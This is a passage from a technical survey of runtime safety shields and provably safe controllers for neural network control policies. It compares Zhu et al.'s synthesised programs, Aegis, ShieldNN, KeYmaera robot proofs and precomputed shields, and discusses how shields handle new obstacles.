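if the state is in invariant 1, use 0.39x − 1.41y; otherwise, if it is in invariant 2, use 0.88x − 2.34y

Each program keeps the machine inside its own invariant, so the machine never leaves the union of the two invariants. The algorithm is not guaranteed to finish, since the regions could keep shrinking forever, but it finished on all the systems in the main experiments. For a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, it needed three branches.

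### From program to shield

The program's proof doesn't cover the network, which may choose different actions. To keep the network in control, Zhu and colleagues use the program as the fallback controller in a shield, which allows the network's action only if the next state is inside the invariant.

Suppose the cart in the earlier example is 1.5 metres from the marker. If the network proposes to move it to 1.9 metres, E will be −0.39, so the shield allows the move. If the network proposes 2.2 metres, E will be 0.84, so the program takes over and moves the cart to 0.75 metres.

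That intervention wasn't necessary, because at 2.2 metres the cart would still have been safe and the program could have brought it back. The shield blocked the move only because the solver had found a smaller invariant than it could have. E = x² − 8 also meets the three conditions and would have allowed the move.

### The direct comparison

Since the program is a complete controller, Zhu and colleagues could test it both alone and as a shield for the network it imitates. They did this on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, and each step lasted 0.01 seconds. They compared performance by the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

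| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions | Extra running time for the shield | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.5 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.8 |
| Data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.7 |
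| Satellite | 0 | 0 | 3.37% | 5.7 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1.4 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.3 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 8.71% | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Tape | 0 | 0 | 2.63% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
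| Magnetic pointer | 0 | 0 | 2.92% | 8.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Blood glucose | 0 | 0 | 5.23% | 2,464 | 2,599 | 1.1 |
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.0 |

The shielded network settled faster than the program on every system, but by widely varying margins. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the network took about 7 seconds and the program took 19. On the DC motor the difference was three thousandths of a second. The median ratio of the program's settling time to the network's is 1.4. Zhu and colleagues write that the gap was sometimes "a factor of two or more" and give CartPole, self-driving and the oscillator as examples. In their table, however, the oscillator's ratio is only 1.6, while data-centre cooling, which they leave out of their examples, has a ratio of 2.7.

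On seven of the systems, the network never did anything unsafe and the shield never intervened, so the comparison there is only between a network and a program that imitates it. The shield still added 2 to 9 percent to the running time. Even the oscillator's 21 percent is far smaller than the 31- to 40-fold increase in Particle World.

On some systems the shield intervened far more often than the network failed on its own. In the 8-car platoon, the network alone had 40 unsafe runs, but the shield intervened 1,080 times. After a correction, the network often proposed another unsafe action in the next step, so the shield kept correcting it until the cars reached a state the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues report that all of these interventions took place in unsafe states.

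For the oscillator, they judged that 74 percent of the 93,703 interventions prevented an unsafe decision. They attributed the rest to the fitting penalty. The network was unsafe so often that the penalty outweighed the reward for imitating it, so the resulting program was cautious and didn't closely resemble the network.

### Does synthesis make a controller slow?

This table doesn't show that a provably safe controller has to settle more slowly than a shielded network. Every program in the experiment was linear or switched between linear rules, and the algorithm chose each one for resembling the network and avoiding unsafe states, not for settling quickly. Another synthesis method could choose the fastest controller among those it can prove safe, and these results don't indicate how well that controller would perform.

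Other experiments suggest that the performance lost by using a simple policy depends on the task. Bastani and colleagues' trees matched their networks on *Pong* and the cart-pole task. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports short programs that swing a pendulum upright almost as well as the policies they came from. Neither group compared its simple policies with a shielded network, though, and most of these policies had no safety proof as strong as Zhu and colleagues'.

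A program that has to respect safety limits may also need to give up some speed, though not necessarily as much as these particular programs did. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for designing a good linear controller, minimises a weighted sum of the machine's deviations and the control effort. Zhu and colleagues found that LQR controllers regularly broke the safety limits, because the method takes no account of unsafe states.

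The shield and the program also depend on the same approximate model. The physics is continuous, but the proof uses Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each hundredth of a second. For a deviation that grows at a rate of 100 percent a second, Euler's method gives a factor of 2.705 after one second, compared with the true factor of 2.718. The error is small, but here it understates the danger. Zhu and colleagues also replace terms such as sines with polynomials that are nearly equal for small angles. Their condition on transitions can allow for bounded disturbances, but they ran the tests in simulation, which couldn't show how well the guarantee would hold on a physical machine.

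### A larger invariant costs more to check

A polynomial of higher degree can fit the boundary of the safe region more closely, so the shield has to intervene less often. Zhu and colleagues measured this on three of their systems:

| System | Degree | Time to find the invariant | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
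| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 2 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving | 4 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 8 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |

The intervention counts are much higher than in the main comparison, where the pendulum's shield intervened 65 times. The set-ups presumably differed, so the table is useful for comparing degrees but not for estimating how often a shield would intervene.

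For the pendulum, raising the degree from 4 to 8 removed a quarter of the interventions and added little running time. For self-driving it removed only 4 percent, and the extra running time almost quadrupled. The platoon has 16 state variables, so a degree-4 polynomial has 4,845 coefficients and a degree-8 polynomial has 735,471, which helps explain why the solver ran out of time. Zhu and colleagues used degree 4 in their main experiments.

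### A cheaper shield with a weaker guarantee

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, wanted to avoid evaluating a long polynomial at every step. Their method, Aegis, also uses a linear program as the fallback controller, but it decides when to intervene by comparing the network's action with the program's. One of their shields for a quadcopter works like this:

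1. Compute the safe action, −0.48η − 1.29ω, where η is the attitude angle and ω the angular velocity.
2. If the network's action differs from it by more than 0.59, execute the safe action.
3. Otherwise, execute the network's action.

Aegis gets its linear program by estimating a linear model of the machine and computing an LQR controller for that model, rather than by imitating the network, which may be unsafe. It then finds the starting states from which this controller would keep the modelled machine safe forever. If that set leaves out any of the required starting states, Aegis adjusts the controller's coefficients to earn more reward from those states and checks again.

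Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the 2019 method on eight simulated control systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The networks alone were unsafe in an average of 79 runs per system. With either shield, there were no unsafe runs. The averages for the two shields were:

| Measure | 2019 method | Aegis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s | 2.2 times |
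| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB | 3.9 times |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 | 1.5 times |
| Time to compute the shield | 337 s | 112 s | 3.0 times |

Aegis more than halved the interventions in one of the driving tasks, but in a 4-car platoon it reduced them only from 18 to 17. Shi and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation the 2019 method needs by restricting its invariants to linear ones, but then it failed to produce a safe shield.

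The two shields give different guarantees, although they are presented as equally effective. Zhu and colleagues' shield checks that the next state is inside an invariant, so its proof covers any mixture of the network's actions and the program's. Aegis proves only that the linear program is safe when it controls the machine at every step. Aegis also lets the network's actions through whenever they are close enough to the program's, and no proof covers those actions. Near the edge of the safe region, even a small difference between the two actions could take the machine outside it.

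The complete shield's safety depends on its threshold, such as the 0.59 for the quadcopter. Aegis sets the threshold with an optimisation algorithm that tries different values in simulation and looks for one that keeps both safety violations and unnecessary interventions low. When Shi and colleagues used random thresholds instead, the average rose to 117 unsafe runs in 1,000, which is worse than having no shield. With a well-chosen threshold, the shield passed all their tests, but 1,000 safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Aegis's lower overhead doesn't make up for this if an engineer needs a proof of safety.

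Shi and colleagues also compared the shielded network with the program alone. On average, the network took 13.3 steps to settle without a shield and 23.6 with one, while the program took 25.1. With the shield, the network lost most of its speed advantage and settled in only 6 percent fewer steps than the program. They attribute the slowdown to a trade-off between safety and stability, but that doesn't explain how an average of one intervention in every three runs could add ten steps to the average settling time.

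This makes the large gaps in the 2019 experiment look less like a general rule. The program in Aegis may have come so close partly because it starts from a controller designed to perform well rather than from an imitation of a network. The two experiments also used different systems and networks, so comparing their averages doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

Aegis can handle only convex safe sets, meaning that the straight line between any two safe states must contain only safe states. Limits on speed or angle usually satisfy this, but an obstacle in the middle of a room does not, because a straight line from one side to the other passes through it. Shi and colleagues say the 2019 method has the same restriction. This seems to be a misreading, since that method requires the set of candidate polynomials to be convex, but not the safe region those polynomials describe, and Zhu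 and colleagues tested it on a car with an added obstacle.

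## Keeping a shield valid when an obstacle appears

A shield enforces only the constraints its designers gave it. The cart's shield, for example, treats cells 10 and above as unsafe and all others as free. If someone leaves a trolley on the track that blocks every cell from 6 on, the old table of allowed actions still lets the cart drive into cell 6.

Solving the safety game again for the new unsafe set gives a smaller safe region, x ≤ 5 at speeds 0 and 1 and x ≤ 4 at speed 2. The old and new shields treat these actions as follows:

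| State | Action | Next state | Old shield | New shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, speed 2 | hold speed | x = 4, speed 2 | allowed | allowed |
| x = 3, speed 2 | hold speed | x = 5, speed 2 | allowed | blocked |
| x = 3, speed 2 | brake | x = 4, speed 1 | allowed | allowed |
| x = 4, speed 2 | hold speed | x = 6, speed 2 | allowed | blocked |
| x = 4, speed 2 | brake | x = 5, speed 1 | allowed | allowed |
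| x = 5, speed 2 | brake | x = 6, speed 1 | allowed | blocked |

At x = 5 and speed 2, the cart can only brake and enter cell 6 or hold its speed and enter cell 7. Both cells are blocked, so no shield can help. A cart at x = 3 and speed 2 reaches that state in one step if it holds its speed, which the old shield allows. The new shield therefore has to be running while the cart is still at x = 3. Whether it can be ready by then depends on how early the cart's sensor detects the trolley and how long the new shield takes to produce.

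### How far the cart has to see

The shield can guard against obstacles the cart hasn't detected yet by treating every cell outside sensor range as blocked. If the sensor covers the next two cells, a cart at speed 2 would reach the second cell still moving at speed 2 and need a third cell to stop in. The shield therefore limits the cart to speed 1. With a range of three cells, the shield can allow speed 2.

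In general, a cart that takes a step at speed v covers v cells, then v − 1, v − 2 and so on while it brakes. It needs a range of

v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 cells

The required range is 3 cells at speed 2, 6 at speed 3 and 10 at speed 4, so it grows roughly with the square of the speed, as braking distance does.

With a sensing range of three cells, a cart at x = 1 and speed 2 detects that cells 2 to 4 are free and may roll on to cell 3. There it detects the trolley in cell 6. It brakes into cell 4, and from there it can still roll to cell 5 and stop.

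This rule forces a cart with a short sensor range to move slowly even on an empty track. It also depends on free cells staying free. If a box falls off a shelf and lands directly in front of the cart, a longer sensor range would not help.

### Computing the shield again

The new shield takes a fraction of a second to compute for the cart, but longer for machines with continuous states. Zhu and colleagues, whose shields consist of a short program and a polynomial invariant, tested recomputation on four changes to the environment made after training. Each time, they left the network as it was, fitted a new program to it in the changed environment, and searched for a new invariant. They used larger networks than in their main experiments, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, so that the policies would be close to optimal in the original environment.

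| System | Change | Unsafe runs, network alone | Time to compute the new shield | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 | 2.91% |
| Pendulum | 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 | 8.11% |
| Pendulum | 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 | 6.53% |
| Self-driving | obstacle added | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 | 8.42% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The first three rows are for changes to the dynamics, and the last is for a new obstacle. The unshielded network failed most often with the obstacle, 203 times. According to Zhu and colleagues, the new shield kept the car from colliding.

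Training the networks from scratch took at least 1,500 seconds, and computing the shield for the obstacle took about a quarter of that time or less. A short round of extra training for the existing network might have been quicker than computing the shield, though. Six and a half minutes is acceptable if an engineer learns of the obstacle before the car sets out, but it is far too long if the obstacle appears on the road, because at 10 m/s the car would travel almost four kilometres in that time. The experiments ran on a desktop computer from around 2018, but faster hardware alone is unlikely to make the computation fast enough.

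The 108,320 interventions average 108 per run, or about 2 percent of all decisions, compared with fewer than nine per run for the heavier pendulum. The network had never learned to avoid the obstacle, so it probably kept proposing to drive towards the obstacle after each correction, much as the network for the 8-car platoon kept repeating its unsafe proposals.

Zhu and colleagues reported how quickly each system settled in their main experiments, but they gave no measure of performance for the changed environments. It is therefore unclear whether the car, with all this correction, drove smoothly round the obstacle or stopped in front of it.

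### Measuring from the obstacle

Some shields don't need recomputing when an obstacle appears, because their rules depend on the distance to an obstacle rather than on map locations. For example, the barrier function for the simulated vehicle with ten obstacles subtracts the braking distance from the distance to the obstacle. An eleventh obstacle only adds another inequality to check.

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, apply the idea to steering. Their filter keeps a car out of a circle around a stationary obstacle. It describes the car's position by its distance r from the centre of the circle and an angle ξ, which is 180 degrees when the car points straight at the obstacle and 0 when it points directly away. The barrier function is

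h = (σ·cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/D − 1/r

where D is the radius of the circle and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much more room the car needs when it is heading towards the obstacle. Ferlez and colleagues used D = 4 metres and σ = 0.48. With these values, h is at least zero if the car is 4 metres away and pointing away from the obstacle, 4.7 metres away and driving past it, or 7.7 metres away and pointing straight at it.

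Speed doesn't appear in the formula, because the filter corrects only the steering and leaves the throttle to the network. In the proof's bicycle model, a car with its wheels at a given angle follows the same curve at any speed.

An algorithm then checks that the car always has a safe steering angle. Ferlez and colleagues prove that every steering angle that is safe at the edge of the accepted region is also safe farther out, so the algorithm only has to check the edge. The only variable there is the car's heading relative to the obstacle, and the algorithm finds an interval of safe steering angles for each heading. At the edge, a car pointing straight at the obstacle must turn its front wheels by at least 42 degrees out of a possible 45. The filter is itself a small neural network built directly from these intervals, and it clips any proposed steering angle that falls outside them.

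If the obstacle is in a new position, r and ξ change but the filter stays the same. The guarantee holds only if the car is in the accepted region when the obstacle appears. If the car first detects the obstacle 6 metres straight ahead, h is already negative, so the car is outside that region.

The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time. In the experiments, the filter received the distance and angle of the nearest obstacle. Suppose one pedestrian stands 5 metres to the side of the car and another 6 metres ahead. The filter responds to the one at the side, and by the time the one ahead becomes the nearest, the car may be too close to turn away.

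### Policies that had never met an obstacle

Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to follow a curved road with stationary pedestrians at random positions. They trained one policy on an empty road, one with pedestrians, and one with both pedestrians and the filter, each for 6,000 episodes. They ran each trained policy for 200 episodes with the filter and 200 without it. In a second test, they shifted the pedestrians randomly from the positions used in training, typically by a metre or two.

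| Policy trained with | Filter in the test | Hit rate | Track completed | Hit rate, pedestrians shifted | Track completed, pedestrians shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | off | 99.5% | 7.6% | 79.5% | 27.5% |
| Empty road | on | 0.5% | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.7% |
| Pedestrians | off | 8.5% | 94.8% | 34% | 71.9% |
| Pedestrians | on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pedestrians and filter | off | 44% | 62.4% | 60% | 50.0% |
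| Pedestrians and filter | on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The policy trained on the empty road is the most informative, because it had never encountered obstacles. Without the filter, it hit a pedestrian in almost every episode. With the filter, it had one collision in 200 episodes and completed 98.8 percent of the track on average. Here, correcting the steering was enough both to avoid the obstacle and to get past it, which Zhu and colleagues' figures can't establish. The pedestrians stood still and the road left room to pass, which made this easier.

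Learned avoidance can depend closely on the training conditions. A small shift in the pedestrians' positions raised the hit rate from 8.5 to 34 percent for the policy that had trained with them, but made no difference when the filter was on. As in the *Snake* games, the policy that trained with a shield did badly without one.

Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining collision to differences between the bicycle model and the simulated car. The 4-metre circle leaves some margin for such differences, since a collision can happen only within 2.3 metres. Zero hits in 200 episodes is still consistent with a true hit rate of up to about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The filter received the pedestrians' exact positions from the simulator, so the tests don't cover detection errors.

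Ferlez and colleagues also tried a new track, a city street instead of an urban highway. They kept the filter unchanged but trained the policies for another 500 episodes on the new track, because the camera images looked so different. The two policies that had originally trained with pedestrians then hit nobody and completed 98 and 97 percent of the track. The policy from the empty road couldn't complete the new track even with the extra training.

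By the end of training, the policy trained with the filter hit the kerb in 30 percent of episodes, compared with 8 percent for the policy trained without it. This happened because steering away from a pedestrian often means steering towards the side of the road, and the filter's unsafe set doesn't include the kerb.

### One proof for every obstacle

A more general approach is to prove a controller safe for obstacles in any position, and for a robot with any braking power, acceleration and reaction time. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. The statements they prove have the form

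F → [α]G

which means that if condition F holds at the start, then G holds after every possible run of the system α. Here α contains both the robot's control program and the differential equations for its motion.

In the simplest version, the robot can always brake along its present curve, and if it has stopped, it can stay where it is. It may choose a new curve and accelerate only if its distance to the obstacle is greater than

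v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v)

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest possible time before its next decision. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at A for the whole interval ε, travelling ε·v + A·ε²/2 and reaching a speed of v + A·ε. It then needs a distance of (v + A·ε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances gives the formula.

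The car from the earlier braking example, travelling at 10 m/s with a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², needs 10 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², the formula requires 11.4 metres when the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and 17.4 metres when it makes one every 0.5 seconds.

The model places the obstacle at an arbitrary point each time the robot checks whether it can accelerate, without using a map, so the proof has to hold for every point. It therefore holds for the nearest obstacle, and a robot that stays clear of the nearest obstacle also stays clear of the others. If the robot discovers an obstacle on the way, the formula needs a new position but the proof doesn't have to be redone.

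This makes the proof usable as a shield. Mitsch and colleagues write that other control algorithms are compatible with their results if a runtime check compares each decision with the proven conditions. A neural network could propose the accelerations and curves, with braking as the fallback when a proposal fails the check.

Moving obstacles require more assumptions, and Mitsch and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety:

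| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | it never hits an obstacle | they never move |
| Passive | no collision happens while it is moving | they have a known top speed |
| Passive friendly | as above, and it stops where obstacles still have room to avoid it | it also knows their minimum braking power and longest reaction time |
| Passive orientation | no collision happens while it is moving, except with obstacles from outside its field of view | they have a known top speed |

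Passive safety increases the distance the robot must keep. The car in the example takes up to 2.14 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 3.2 metres in that time.

A passively safe robot may still stop in a place where an approaching cyclist can't avoid it. For passive friendly safety, the robot has to leave the obstacle a distance of V²/(2bₒ) + τ·V, where V is the obstacle's top speed, bₒ its braking deceleration and τ its reaction time. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s who reacts within a second and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 10 metres. The proof shows that every run of the robot leaves this distance and that the obstacle then has at least one way to stop in time, but it doesn't guarantee that the obstacle will stop.

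None of these assumptions allows for an obstacle that suddenly appears in front of the robot. Static safety assumes that obstacles don't move, and passive safety assumes that they move no faster than a maximum speed. In practice, a glass door that the sensor detects only from a metre away has the same effect as one that suddenly appears there. Mitsch and colleagues extended their models to include errors in measured position and speed, and passive orientation safety accounts for a limited field of view, but the proof still wouldn't cover an object within view that the sensor misses.

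The simple distance formula can also be very restrictive, because it leaves out the robot's direction of travel. A wall one metre to the side restricts the robot as much as a wall one metre ahead. With the values above, a robot driving parallel to such a wall could accelerate only at speeds below about 2.5 m/s. Accounting for direction requires a more detailed model of the robot's motion, which increases the computation the shield needs.

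### Combining shields computed in advance

Corsi and colleagues use such a model for a robot that explores unknown surroundings. The robot's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and each action combines a forward speed with a turning rate. The robot sees a square that extends one unit from it in each direction. The coarsest grid they tested divides this square into 20 by 20 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle.

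Corsi and colleagues compute 400 shields in advance, each for the case in which one particular cell is blocked. When the robot sees obstacles, it combines the shields for the cells they occupy. This avoids preparing a separate shield for each of the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles. It also avoids computing a new shield from scratch whenever the view changes, which would be slow.

It first takes the intersection of the relevant shields, keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave states with no allowed action. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a fork in its track, too fast to stop. The shield for a crate on the left branch allows only the right branch, and the shield for a crate on the right branch allows only the left. If there are crates on both branches, no action is allowed by both shields.

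The algorithm therefore has to remove such dead ends. It uses the same rounds of deletion as in the safety game, starting from the actions left after the intersection. Because the intersection has already eliminated many transitions, each round is faster than in a computation from scratch, and the algorithm needs fewer rounds.

Starting from the intersection does not rule out any controller that avoids both obstacles. Such a controller also avoids each obstacle separately, so every action it takes is on both lists. Conversely, a controller that uses only actions on both lists and never reaches a dead end avoids both obstacles. Corsi and colleagues use this argument to prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid.

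### Handing over to the next shield

The robot's view moves with it, so it needs a new shield at every step. The area outside the view could contain anything, so Corsi and colleagues surround the visible square with an artificial fence and treat the fence as an obstacle. This is the same precaution as treating the cart's unseen cells as blocked.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Corsi and colleagues claimed that the fence was enough to guarantee a safe transition from each shield to the next. The current version contains a counterexample. A robot starts in the middle of a clear view and can stay safe only with a manoeuvre that needs all the visible space. It steps to the right, as its shield allows. An obstacle comes into view on the right, while some free space on the left drops out of view and counts as fenced off. The remaining space is too small for the manoeuvre, so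 the new shield has no safe action.

The robot isn't actually in danger, because the space on the left is still free. The old shield had planned to use it, and that plan still works. The corrected rule is therefore:

1. Compute a shield for the new view.
2. If the robot's current state is in the safe region of the new shield, switch to it.
3. Otherwise keep using the old shield, and keep track of where the robot is in the old view.

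The proof of this rule shows that the robot always has a safe action. If the robot switches, the new shield has a safe action for its current state. If it doesn't switch, the old shield still has one, because it only allows actions that keep the robot inside that shield's safe region. The proof assumes that all obstacles are stationary, including those the robot hasn't seen yet. If a person walked into the part of the old view that the robot can no longer see, the old shield would treat that space as free. The robot also needs a valid shield for its first view, since there is no earlier one to fall back on.

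The cart doesn't have this problem because it only moves forwards, and the cells it needs for braking are always ahead of it and in view.

### Is it fast enough?

Corsi and colleagues measured the preparation time on a personal computer for three grids:

| Width of a position cell | Building the model | Computing the separate shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
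| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

They then ran 70 randomly generated navigation tasks on each grid, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the prepared shields was almost always faster than computing a new one, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. On average, each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that the method is practical, but their modelled robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so a shield that takes a second to compute is ready ten steps late. In the plots for the finest grid, the axis for average time per step extends to 10 seconds for combined shields and 15 for recomputed ones. At its top speed of 0.4 units a second, the robot can travel from the centre of its view to the edge in 2.5 seconds.

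The robot could avoid this by following the old shield while the computer works on the next one, since under the handover rule the old shield stays valid for as long as the robot uses it. The robot would have to stay inside the old view until the new shield was ready, then check the new shield against its position at that moment. This would be safe but slow, and on the finest grid the robot might spend much of its time waiting at the edge of what it had already seen.

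These experiments also provide little evidence of how a policy copes with an obstacle it doesn't know about, because only the shield had a limited view. The policy knew the whole map from the start and could plan its route accordingly. Even so, the robot sometimes got stuck on the way to its goal.

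## Getting round a new obstacle

A shield that works perfectly can still leave a robot stopped in front of an obstacle for ever, because waiting there breaks no safety rule. In Ferlez and colleagues' simulation, the shielded car got past the pedestrians because its network kept driving along the road and the shield only had to correct its course to one side. If getting round an obstacle requires a different plan, whether the robot reaches its goal depends on which action the shield substitutes for the one it blocks.

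### Two lanes and a crate

Suppose a robot drives on a track with two lanes of six cells each, numbered 0 to 5. In each step it can go forward one cell, switch to the same cell of the other lane, or stay. The goal is cell 5 of lane 0. A network trained on the empty track always proposes "forward" in lane 0, which takes the robot from cell 2 to the goal in three steps. While the robot is in cell 2, someone leaves a crate in cell 3 of lane 0.

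The shield blocks "forward" and can replace it with "stay" or "switch lane". If it always picks "stay", the robot remains in cell 2 for ever, because the network keeps proposing "forward". If it picks "switch lane", the robot moves to lane 1, which is clear to the end. But if the network has learned to return to lane 0 whenever the robot is in lane 1, the shield allows the return because it is safe, and the robot goes back and forth between the lanes without getting closer to the goal.

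Returning at once was fine on the empty track. From cell 2 of lane 1, the robot needs three forward moves and one switch, which take four steps in any order. A network that learned to switch at the last moment would get past the crate with the same shield. Tests on the empty track can't show which network will get stuck, because both reach the goal equally fast.

A synthesised controller handles the crate by repeating the backward search from the goal, with the crate's cell marked as unsafe. The search gives the number of steps to the goal from every cell:

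| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 0, empty track | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane 0, with the crate | 7 | 6 | 5 | blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Lane 1, with or without the crate | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every action the controller takes lowers this number by one. The number is 5 in cell 2 of lane 0 and 4 in the adjacent cell of lane 1, so the controller switches lanes. Switching back would raise the number to 5, so the controller goes forward. It passes the crate, returns to lane 0 in cell 4 or 5, and arrives after five steps.

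### What the new search can reuse

The finite model lists which cells the robot may reach next from each cell with each action. A crate doesn't change how the robot moves, so that list is still correct. The engineer only has to relabel cell 3 of lane 0 as unsafe and run the search again.

Relabelling saves a lot of time when the list is slow to compute. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, timed the two stages separately. They computed shields rather than controllers that reach a goal, but started from the same kind of finite model.

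Reed and Lahijanian had no equations of motion. They recorded 1,000 transitions under each action of a simulated system with two state variables, then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A neural network first transforms the inputs to make the predictions more accurate. They then divided the state space into cells and computed where the system might land from each cell under each action. The result is an interval Markov decision process like the one Adams and colleagues built for their car, but its probability ranges also allow for errors in the learned predictions. The bound on those errors assumes that the real motion is smooth to a known degree.

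The algorithm that builds a shield from this model starts by allowing every action in every cell. For each action, it computes the highest probability of a violation that any later choice of allowed actions could produce. It deletes actions whose probability reaches a limit, 5 percent in the experiments, and repeats the calculation until no more actions are deleted. If this would delete every action in a cell, it keeps the least risky one, and the guarantee doesn't cover that cell. Because the algorithm assumes the worst later choices, the limit applies to a whole run, not just to one decision.

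Reed and Lahijanian call this shield maximally permissive, which is true only in a limited sense. Suppose a machine has two successive chances to take a 3 percent risk. Taking both gives a total risk of 5.9 percent, which exceeds the limit, so the algorithm forbids the risk at the first chance and allows it at the second. A policy that takes the risk only at the first chance stays within the limit, but the shield still overrides it. This fits the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

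The two stages took very different amounts of time:

| System | Building the finite model | Computing the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, no obstacles | 966.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Two variables, obstacles | 966.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Two variables, obstacles and a rule about drying off | 970.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Satellite, six variables | 17 hours | 273.1 s |

Most of the time in the first column went into computing where the system might land, which doesn't depend on the obstacles. The column also includes the time to combine the model with the safety rule, a step that took 1 to 4 seconds for the two-variable systems and has to be repeated when labels change. Adding an obstacle to a finished model should therefore take about 5 seconds at most, compared with 16 minutes from scratch. Reed and Lahijanian did not measure this saving directly because they built a new model for each environment.

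For the satellite, combining the model with the rule took an hour, so changing a label would still take more than an hour. The rule was also weak, since it only required the satellite to stay safe for the next two one-minute steps. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no action that was guaranteed to provide it.

The two-variable shields had no violations from a million random starting states over 1,000 steps each. In the environment with the drying rule, the agent had trained only to travel between a reward zone and a charging station, without information about the rest of the space. With the shield on, it could still visit both repeatedly. A shield that guarantees only safety therefore doesn't always stop a policy from reaching its goals. Reed and Lahijanian conclude that their shield does not interfere with the task, but a result from one environment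 doesn't establish that for others.

### When relabelling is not enough

Relabelling works on whole cells. In Reed and Lahijanian's method, cell borders have to follow obstacle borders. If a new obstacle covers only part of a cell, the engineer can mark the whole cell as unsafe, which keeps the guarantee but may rule out a gap the robot could use. If someone put a thin post at the edge of lane 1, next to the crate, the search would find no route, even if the robot could fit past the post.

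Dividing the cell into smaller pieces could reopen the gap, but the algorithm would then need to compute the transitions into and out of each piece. The algorithm could often have to do this with grids like the one Adams and colleagues made for their car, because a new obstacle on the open part of the road would probably fall in a large cell.

A moving obstacle causes a different problem, because its label is correct only for a moment. Suppose the crate sits on a cart that changes lanes every time the robot does. The controller could run a new search at every step and still switch lanes for ever, as the network does. It can plan for the cart's movements only if the model includes the cart's position. For the two-lane track, the model then needs 144 combinations of robot and cart positions instead of 12 cells, and a new list of transitions.

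Some obstacles also change how the robot moves. If a barrel leaks oil onto the track, an action that used to move the robot one cell may now make it slide through several. Marking the barrel's cell as unsafe doesn't correct the model's transitions for the surrounding cells. If the engineer learned the model from data, someone has to record new data on the oily surface.

A planner's map may also leave out an obstacle. Delgrange and colleagues' planner uses a map of rooms and doors, which doesn't show a crate in the middle of a room, and the planner's success probabilities come from rooms without the crate. If there is another route, the engineer can make the planner avoid that room. Otherwise the policy for that room has to get past an obstacle that was absent in training, just as a network without a planner would.

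Even when relabelling works, the robot must stay safe during the search, and it can switch to the new controller only in a state from which that controller works.

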